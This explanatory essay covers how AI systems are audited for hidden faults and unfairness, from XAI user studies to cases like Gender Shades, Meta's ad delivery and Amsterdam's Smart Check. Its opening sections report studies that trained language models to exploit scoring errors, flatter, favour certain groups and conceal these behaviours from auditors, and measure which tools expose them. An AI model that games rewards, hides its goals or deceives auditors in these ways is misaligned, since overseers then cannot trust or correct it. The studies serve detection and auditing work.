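When an audit finds nothing, either there was nothing to find or the audit was too weak. Researchers can help distinguish these cases by having one group train a known fault into a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to search for it. The share of planted faults the auditors find measures the audit's power, much as a statistician calculates how often a test would detect a gap of a given size.

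In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The result is consistent with the case for deeper access, but four teams are very few, and the result doesn't show whether the parameters or the training data made the difference.

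Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They created 56 models by using four training recipes to plant each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were also trained not to confess, in a milder or a stricter form. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if at least one guess was right.

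| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many simulated user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus records of an automated audit with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus an intervention meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

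The three best tools do not need access to activations, although the company must let the auditor bypass the normal chat format. They worked because a helper model generated many varied inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that use the model's internals helped only on the easier models. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they made the agent slightly worse. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points.

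Several of the failures came from the agent rather than the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered a plain text-continuation tool, the agent never used it. In a model that faked solutions to competitive programming problems, a sparse autoencoder pointed to that type of problem, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the fault. The honesty intervention led models to report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may make better use of the tools.

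The planted behaviour closest to discrimination was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, and no tool based on the model's internals helped. Simulated user messages exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, which indicated which group to test. The agent then ran what was essentially a paired test, comparing how the model treated people from different companies.

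These rates show how much a clean result is worth. Suppose one model in five has a hidden fault, and auditors never raise a false alarm. If an audit finds 58% of faults, the chance that a model still has one after a clean audit is

0.2 × 0.42 / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) = 9.5%

The average success rate on the hardest group of models is 22.2%, which gives a chance of 16.3%, only slightly below the original 20%. The assumption about false alarms is generous, since AuditBench does not penalise the nine wrong guesses that can accompany a right one. Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones, because narrow retraining tends to leave readable traces in a model's activations.

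## Do these tools help the people who use them?

In the AuditBench experiments, the AI agent often ignored a useful tool or believed a misleading result. People do this too, so a method that works as designed may still fail to help anyone. Help can also mean different things. A recruiter might like the explanations that come with her screening software, learn to predict its scores, notice more of its mistakes, or choose better candidates. Her employer mostly cares whether she chooses well, and her approval of the software is weak evidence that she does.

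### Liking an explanation and understanding a model

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was only a survey, in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps as easy to understand and trustworthy. In another, 118 people without medical expertise each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations did better than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

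In a third study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and a saliency map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the map was added, but the second gain was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the benefit came from the prediction, which a survey about the maps would not have shown.

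It is harder for a tool to help people understand a model than to win their approval. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested understanding among 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated apartment sale prices with help from a simple linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model used two facts about each apartment or eight, and whether participants could see its formula.

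For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight inputs. This made their estimates less accurate, because the model was better than they were on average. In the first experiment they also reported slightly more confidence in the model, but they didn't follow it more closely. The researchers had designed that experiment to detect a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

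### Noticing when the model is wrong

The same experiments included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate for the apartment was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed the cause.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment by giving them too much to look at. Two later results support this. When participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, those who could see the formula corrected the model's errors better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

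The researchers found the same effect when they repeated the experiment at typical US prices, but the evidence comes mainly from one very strange apartment. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula didn't clearly change how far people moved away from the model's price. The result is a good reason to test a readable model on its users, but it doesn't show that readable models generally make people worse at spotting errors.

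*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) examined whether two interpretability tools helped data scientists find common faults in data and models. One tool was SHAP, and the other fitted additive models like the one that exposed the asthma problem. Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use the tools and surveyed another 197. According to Jude's (2020) summary of the paper, the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. This somewhat weakens the case for readable curves. The asthma curve helped because somebody doubted it, and a data scientist who assumes that the display is right will probably not look for a reason to doubt it.

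*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of whether explanations protect people from a bad model. The study randomised 457 US hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with or without image-based explanations. Each clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure in two written cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and the table shows how it changed with AI.

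| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model did much more harm than the standard model did good. Explanations reduced the harm by 2.3 points, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could easily be chance. Explanations may have prevented more than half of the harm, or made it worse. Even if they reduced it by 7.2 points, clinicians would have been better off without the biased model. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on this kind of explanation as a safeguard, and has to find the bias before clinicians start using the model.

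### When explanations improve decisions

Some experiments find a benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports one, but the study used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such cases, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will raise their accuracy.

Suppose a recruiter reviews 100 yes/no recommendations and follows 80% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Adding explanations makes all the advice more convincing, so she now follows 90% of the correct recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones.

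| Correct recommendations | Her correct decisions without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 80 | 90 |
| 80 of 100 | 80% of 80 + 50% of 20 = 74 | 90% of 80 + 20% of 20 = 76 |
| 50 of 100 | 80% of 50 + 50% of 50 = 65 | 90% of 50 + 20% of 50 = 55 |

The explanations have the same effect on her in every row, yet they look very helpful with a perfect model and harmful with a poor one. In the middle row her accuracy rises even though she catches four of the AI's 20 mistakes, down from ten. Researchers who measured only average accuracy would count this as a success. They should therefore report how often people follow correct advice separately from how often they follow incorrect advice.

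Studies suggest that the type of explanation matters. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues on predicting people's incomes. When the AI was right, people who saw similar examples were more accurate than people with no AI help. When it was wrong, explanations that listed the important inputs tended to make people rely on it too much. The paper adds that there is too little evidence on how such lists affect accuracy, particularly for tabular data. This gap is serious because credit and hiring models often use tabular data.

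To help, an explanation must also contain something the person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments to check for this. The method calculates how accurate an ideal decision-maker could be using only the information in people's own judgements, and how accurate they could be with the explanation as well. If the two results are close, the explanation could have improved accuracy only slightly, however well people used it.

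In one experiment, on detecting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and none of the explanations helped much. This is plausible, because most readers can tell a happy review from an angry one, while few know what a fake review looks like. The paper suggests first asking a sample of people to do the task without explanations, and choosing the explanations that best cover what they miss. An employer could do this with its recruiters at little cost.

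*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) examines how many people outperformed the AI advising them. Of 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction, 24 (30%) did so. The share was similar for people who also read a neutral explanation written by a language model, and lower when the researchers had manipulated the explanation's persuasiveness. With 80 people, the true share for predictions alone could be anywhere from about 20% to 40%, so small differences between the groups mean little. But the experiment gives no reason to think that the fluent explanations language models easily produce help people beat the AI.

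*Beyond AI advice* (2026) pooled data from earlier experiments, including 16 conditions in which people saw AI advice with an explanation. These covered 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. The paper compared explained advice with a method in which a person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Independent judgement was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. In one of the datasets, adding explanations to the advice did not improve accuracy, while independent judgement improved it by 3 percentage points.

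The method did worse only in a study of deceptive hotel reviews, where people on their own were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing, so a tie-breaker could add almost nothing. Every disagreement also takes up a second person's time, which the accuracy figures leave out. For a hospital or a benefits agency that already asks for second opinions, independent judgement looks more worthwhile than explanations. It also fits the apartment experiment, in which people corrected the model better after committing to their own estimate.

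All of these results concern accuracy, but people whose decisions are accurate on average can still treat groups unequally. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) measured fairness in an experiment on parole decisions and found an improvement. The paper also warns that judging human-AI teams by accuracy alone risks encouraging unfair decisions. Its finding doesn't contradict the disappointing results above, because it concerns a different outcome. This is one experiment on one kind of decision, but it suggests that an explanation is more likely to work when it is designed to address the specific problem people are meant to notice.

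### Fairness toolkits in daily work

Toolkits such as Fairlearn are meant for developers and auditors, who run into difficulties before they have any results to interpret. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 35 people at 24 organisations who audit AI systems or build audit tools. It also cites a survey of 152 audit practitioners, of whom 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360 but only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit. Many auditors therefore have tools to measure a disparity but no agreed procedure for choosing which one to measure.

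In the interviews, one auditor at a civil society group said that even with a legal benchmark in mind, it was unclear which metrics to use, and asked, "What are we auditing for?" Some interviewees found the available checklists too vague, while others complained that they covered only fairness and left out privacy or transparency. A startup employee described a communications gap between lawyers and engineers. A participant at a large technology company wanted regulators to publish a legal minimum in plain language, with technically feasible ways to meet it and a set of best practices. That request seems sensible, since a software library cannot choose between incompatible measures for its user.

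Practitioners also found it hard to fit tools to their tasks, and often adapted existing tools or built their own. A journalist explained that programs for collecting data from websites need customising for almost every investigation and "break all the time". Getting data from companies brings other problems, because a company may ask auditors to disclose what they are looking for before it grants access. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, which also draws on 35 interviews, adds that evaluation tools often work in only one language. Benchmarks in six languages showed that a language model's performance in one language is a poor guide to its performance in another.

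Most toolkits give little help with involving the people a system affects. Auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that involving these people would help them anticipate a wider range of harms. They also worried about token consultation and thought participants should get fair pay. The catalogue accompanying the interviews contains only six tools for setting standards with affected groups, compared with 75 statements of principles.

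The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts, mostly in North America, so the interviews are good evidence of what goes wrong but not of how often. Some of the complaints have more to do with power than with software, since no toolkit can make a company hand over its records.

Other studies of fairness-testing software report more basic faults. Johnson and colleagues summarise these as broken dependencies, limited documentation and an assumption that users are experts in machine learning. Their remedy is Bita, a chatbot for software testers. A tester describes a system in ordinary language, and Bita searches a collection of research on fairness testing and suggests what to check.

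Johnson and colleagues tried Bita on descriptions of two products. For a sign language translator, it flagged that the test plan left out older signers and differences in signing speed. For an app-connected lipstick, it suggested testing with different skin tones, different lighting and users with limited motor control. These suggestions are sensible, and a tester who knew nothing about fairness might have missed them. However, the researchers used a fixed set of prompts they had written themselves, and no professional testers took part. The trial shows that Bita can produce relevant ideas, but not that testers would find more faults with it than with a checklist or an ordinary chatbot.

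The paper also compares Bita with 42 existing tools on six criteria, and only Bita meets them all. This is unsurprising, because the criteria include a conversational interface with answers grounded in fairness research. The comparison is also unreliable. According to the text, 39 of the tools detect bias, but the table marks only 22 as doing so. It marks AI Fairness 360 "no", although that tool's main purpose is to measure bias.

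### How many tools has anyone tested?

Auditors have many tools for measuring disparities but few for persuading anyone to fix them. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 tools, and 435 in the latest version of their study. More than 180 help people formulate or manage standards, and more than 115 analyse a system's performance, including its fairness. Only two are mainly for communicating the results of an audit, and fewer than 15 support advocacy afterwards.

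Most of these tools reach users without published evidence that they work. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools and found some validation for 82 of them (36.3%). It reports 151 tools without any, but the total implies 144. The review counted hypothetical case studies and tests of whether the code runs as validation, so the share with evidence of better decisions must be smaller, though the review doesn't report that figure. Some developers may also have tested their tools without publishing the results.

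The validated tools mostly serve technical staff. Of the 82, 78% address the work of developers. About nine (11%) address end-users, who act on a system's output, such as our recruiter, and eight (9.8%) address affected communities, the people it is used to assess. Most of the tools for affected communities only help monitor a system already in use, when it may have harmed them.

An untested tool can do harm by spreading a bad method. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a World Privacy Forum report, examined governance tools published mainly by governments and international organisations. More than 38% of them mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that researchers have shown to be problematic when used out of context. So did at least 12 entries in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. Kaye and Dixon compare this to the "off-label" use of a medicine. The four-fifths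 rule was similarly taken out of context when it moved from employment law into general-purpose software.

The 38% is an upper limit on the share of documents that give bad advice, because it includes those that only mention a measure as well as those that recommend it. Still, a small agency looking for guidance would reasonably assume that somebody had checked the methods in an official catalogue. Kaye and Dixon want publishers of these catalogues to review what they list, document its intended use and look for conflicts of interest.

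When researchers do evaluate a tool, they usually study its usability, meaning how easily people can put it into practice. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications about 27 tools, chosen for variety from an initial list of 243. Most of the evaluations were small studies in which individuals tried out a tool and talked about it. Very few examined effectiveness, meaning whether using the tool causes the intended change in a real organisation.

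Usability research is worthwhile because people can't benefit from a toolkit they can't install. But it can favor the wrong design. Berman and colleagues found that evaluations often measure how well a tool fits people's existing way of working, even when the tool is meant to change it. For example, a checklist that makes a team stop and reconsider its label may annoy the team and so get a poor rating.

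A laboratory experiment can go further and show whether a tool produces the desired result under ideal conditions, which Berman and colleagues call efficacy. But a developer who finds a gap in the laboratory doesn't have to convince a manager to delay a product. To measure effectiveness in practice, researchers would have to compare similar teams with and without the tool and follow what they build. Berman and colleagues admit that this is difficult when both the tools and the teams' methods keep changing. They point out that education researchers manage to run controlled studies of new teaching methods despite similar disruption, such as pupils changing classes and schools closing during a trial.

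## Do audits lead to fairer systems?

Because few researchers have followed a tool into a real organisation, the best evidence on whether audits change anything comes from a handful of cases that outsiders tracked for years. An audit helps the people whom a system judges only if four things happen:

1. The auditor finds a real problem.
2. Someone with the power to change the system learns of it.
3. That person changes the system.
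4. Outcomes improve for the people affected.

Any step between an audit and a fairer outcome can fail. An employer in New York can publish a low impact ratio and lawfully do nothing about it. In the health care case, a better label removed most of the measured bias, but the researchers did not follow patients to see whether they got more care.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the audit caused a change. Suppose an audit finds that a product misclassifies 30% of a group, and a year later the figure is 10%. The whole industry may have improved, or the company may already have been developing a new version. Auditors also tend to pick systems that look bad, and if chance raised the first figure, the second will usually be lower even if the product hasn't changed.

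Researchers can estimate an audit's effect by comparing the audited products with similar ones that nobody audited. If the error rate fell from 30% to 10% in the audited products and from 28% to 15% in the others over the same year, the estimated effect of the audit is a reduction of (30 − 10) − (28 − 15) = 7 percentage points, rather than the full 20. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the audit.

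### Gender Shades

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They tested the products, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

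In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |
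| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the companies did not close the gap by making their products worse for everyone else.

The first audit did not include Amazon and Kairos, so their starting error rates are unknown and a difference-in-differences estimate is impossible. Still, Amazon is very unlikely to have improved as much as the named companies. To match IBM's fall of 17.7 points, the smallest among them, Amazon's error rate would have had to start at 49%, close to the rate expected from random guessing. Kairos would have had to start at 40%, which is less implausible. The sample is only five companies, and the named ones could have tuned their products to the photographs in the test.

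*Saving Face* (2020) used a different set of photographs. By then Raji and Buolamwini had publicly named Amazon as well, and Amazon had released an update. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst results for four groups, defined by skin type and gender, was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.10 for Clarifai, a competitor. Amazon's improvement after being named is probably the best evidence that publicly naming companies works, at least in this market.

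But Microsoft and Amazon still had large gaps on tasks the audits had not covered. *Saving Face* suggests that companies may fix only what auditors test publicly. None of these figures goes beyond the third step of the chain, and a product that guesses gender more accurately does not obviously make anyone better off.

### Facebook's housing advertisements

The advertising case took longer and achieved more. An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Facebook's software then selects who in that audience sees the advertisement. In 2016, ProPublica showed that housing advertisers could exclude African Americans from the target audience. Facebook promised to fix the problem, and in a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance it agreed to change its targeting tools. A later audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues found that the replacement for one tool still produced demographically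 biased audiences.

By then Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues had also found a problem with how Facebook delivered advertisements. They ran pairs of ads with the same target audience and showed that Facebook's software delivered them unevenly by race and gender, even when the advertiser had targeted neutrally.

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, under the Fair Housing Act, and settled the same day. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also agreed to stop using the biased targeting tool for housing and to build what became the Variance Reduction System. The settlement defines variance by comparing two distributions. One is how Facebook's advertisements of every kind have recently reached the target audience, and the other is how this particular advertisement did:

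variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of all recent views − group's share of this advertisement's views|

If men account for 45% of recent views in the target audience but 38% of the views of a housing advertisement, the variance is ½ × (7 + 7) = 7%. The system measures this variance repeatedly while the advertisement runs and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the shares closer together. Meta uses BISG to estimate race from surnames and postcodes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that Meta first covered gender and race, and later added age.

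*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the first fully independent test. The researchers bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements, for products such as golf and hair care, and labelled one of each pair as housing to switch the system on. Each pair ran at the same time, so the test gives much better causal evidence than a before-and-after comparison. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was always above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate the target shares from the system's own results, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. However, the raw figures also changed, with Black people making up 60–65% of those who saw the hair advertisement without the system and 43–44% with it.

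So the repair works, by the measure in the settlement. That measure leaves a lot out:

- It counts views instead of people. An advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero.
- For race, Meta has to bring only 81% of larger housing advertisements below 10% variance. If advertising budgets resemble those in a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% would account for 79% of all views. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta leaves out the largest ones, only that it could.
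- Meta can meet the target by showing the advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more in the other.

Across the 36 pairs, switching the system on cut the number of people reached by 9.8% and raised the cost per thousand people reached by 12.0%. In four of six comparisons for the hair advertisement, both groups saw it less. When the researchers instead split the same budget equally among four groups and ran a separate campaign for each, they nearly always reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. *Into the Unknown* (2026) adds that Meta's system does not affect advertisements on other companies' platforms.

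Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, as it had promised in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as employment or credit, 55–60% of the people who saw it were Black, not far from the result without the system. This finding rests on one advertisement and three repetitions, but it suggests that the system had a strong effect only for housing, where Meta had agreed binding targets with the government.

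The official checks would not have revealed any of this. An outside reviewer, proposed and paid by Meta with the government's consent, recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies. The reviewer runs no test advertisements and gets no information about costs. According to the Justice Department, the court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Imana and colleagues took their measurements before that date. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) would rather have platforms ask users which housing, job and credit advertisements they want to see.

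### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do all of this before any harm occurred. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, software to select welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers made these selections by judgement, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The Netherlands had also just learned that its national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data, describe the project in unusual detail.

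The city chose an explainable boosting machine, the additive model described earlier, with 15 inputs such as assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so each training label was an investigator's opinion. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

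Objections from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, led the city to drop some inputs, including age. But in March 2022 the committee still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city then tested the model on a year of recent applications, without affecting the applicants. The table compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model in four ways.

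| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had decided to equalise wrong flags as a share of each whole group, so that the burden of needless investigations would be spread evenly. By that measure, the rate for non-Dutch applicants was about 1.3 times the rate for Dutch applicants. Their false positive rate, in the next row, was 1.7 times as high, but by the last measure Dutch applicants came off worse. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they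 instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To fix the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. After retraining, the gap by nationality nearly disappeared, but the gap between men and women remained, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. Still, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, and at this point it would have passed an audit that used the city's own criterion.

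In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than people of other nationalities.

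More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the model's threshold was too low and it flagged too many people. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would give a z of only 1.4. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, z would be 2.1.

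The project's staff wanted another year, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that he could not have justified an algorithm with such a bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The tools arguably worked in Amsterdam. The city tested its model on live cases, found that it was unfair and not very useful, and dropped it after a few months. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, instead says that the city used everything in "the responsible-AI tool kit" on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". The Participation Council had reached that conclusion before the bias tests began and without statistics. Better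 safeguards might not have changed its mind. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal barely reduced benefit recipients' opposition to AI in welfare decisions.

Both readings fit the facts. The tests gave an official grounds to stop the project but did little to produce a model worth keeping, and no test could settle whether a city should score its poorest residents at all. The readable model helped outsiders examine the project, but nobody foresaw from it that the bias would reverse.

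The audit found both Smart Check and the caseworkers' process unfair, so applicants gained little when Amsterdam ended only the automated one. The city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds this the difficult part of the decision. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' bias.

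### Audit washing

De Zwart's complaint resembles a broader criticism that audits give systems credibility they have not earned. The best-known version is in Goodman and Trehu's *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022). According to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices*, they argue that a badly designed audit is at best meaningless and at worst can distract from harm or excuse it.

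There is solid evidence that organisations claim more than their audits establish. In New York, a vendor advertised that an audit had ensured its features were free of bias. Some auditors there analysed random numbers. Meta could truthfully announce that a reviewer had verified its compliance, but readers were unlikely to know that the reviewer had only checked Meta's arithmetic on Meta's data. Amsterdam offers a milder example. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the tool as out of use but still describes the model as treating groups more equally than current practice and judging applications better than staff. The pilot contradicted both claims.

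There is much less evidence for the second half of the charge, that audits make matters worse. Showing this would require evidence that customers, courts or regulators scrutinise an audited system less than they otherwise would. None of these cases includes such a measurement, and in the Facebook case the audits clearly increased scrutiny.

Goodman and Trehu think that audits could hold companies to account but that current practice is inadequate, according to the summary of their report in The Living Library's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*. They argue that internal audits easily become "safety-washing", that external audits need credible standards, and that standards written by the industry lack that credibility. This seems right, but a standard for how to audit would not have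 helped much in New York, where the law let employers ignore the result.

### When an improvement does not last

Even a real improvement in fairness can fade, and an improvement can appear without anyone having made it. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied how Cook County, Illinois, values homes for property tax. Grotto and colleagues had shown in 2017 that the county overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid too large a share of the tax. A new assessor then replaced the old formulas and manual adjustments with boosted trees and better data. The assessor introduced the new system in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023, so Liu could compare each area with those that didn't have it yet.

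In Chicago in 2020, if the county valued a $200,000 home at its full price, it would typically have valued a $543,000 home at about 65% of its price. The new system removed about half of this distortion, raising the 65% to about 81%, and the improvement lasted for the two years Liu measured. The estimate is fairly uncertain, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.08 in two versions of the analysis.

The same system had no detectable effect in the southern suburbs, although valuations there had started out as unfair as Chicago's. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods there and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The county's valuations stayed fixed between updates, so cheap homes became less overvalued without any action by the county. Anyone who measured the gap at the start and end of a period between updates would have found that it had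 shrunk by nearly a fifth, and might have credited an audit or a new policy. The boom stalled in 2023, just as the new system set its values from recent prices, so the system overvalued homes in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest. Liu recommends timing audits by market movements instead of the calendar.

Language models themselves can change between audits. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, then repeated the test over 13 months. By the second round, providers had retired two of the original four models and withdrawn a third from the service used for testing. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities, which can act as a proxy for class or race, had fallen to about four fifths of its original size.

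That preference appeared in every model in every round, so the problem persisted after the products in which Facchini first found it were gone. An employer in New York may rely on a bias audit for a year, but the providers in this study promised between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model. Facchini proposes repeating the audit whenever the model changes and recording which version produced each answer.

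A repair can also move discrimination to a stage that nobody is checking. Facchini cites a study of ride-hailing by Mejia and Parker. Earlier research had found discrimination when passengers requested a ride, and the companies had since changed what drivers could see about a passenger before accepting. Mejia and Parker no longer found discrimination in requests. They found it in cancellations, after drivers had accepted the ride and could see more about the passenger, so a second audit of requests alone would have missed it.
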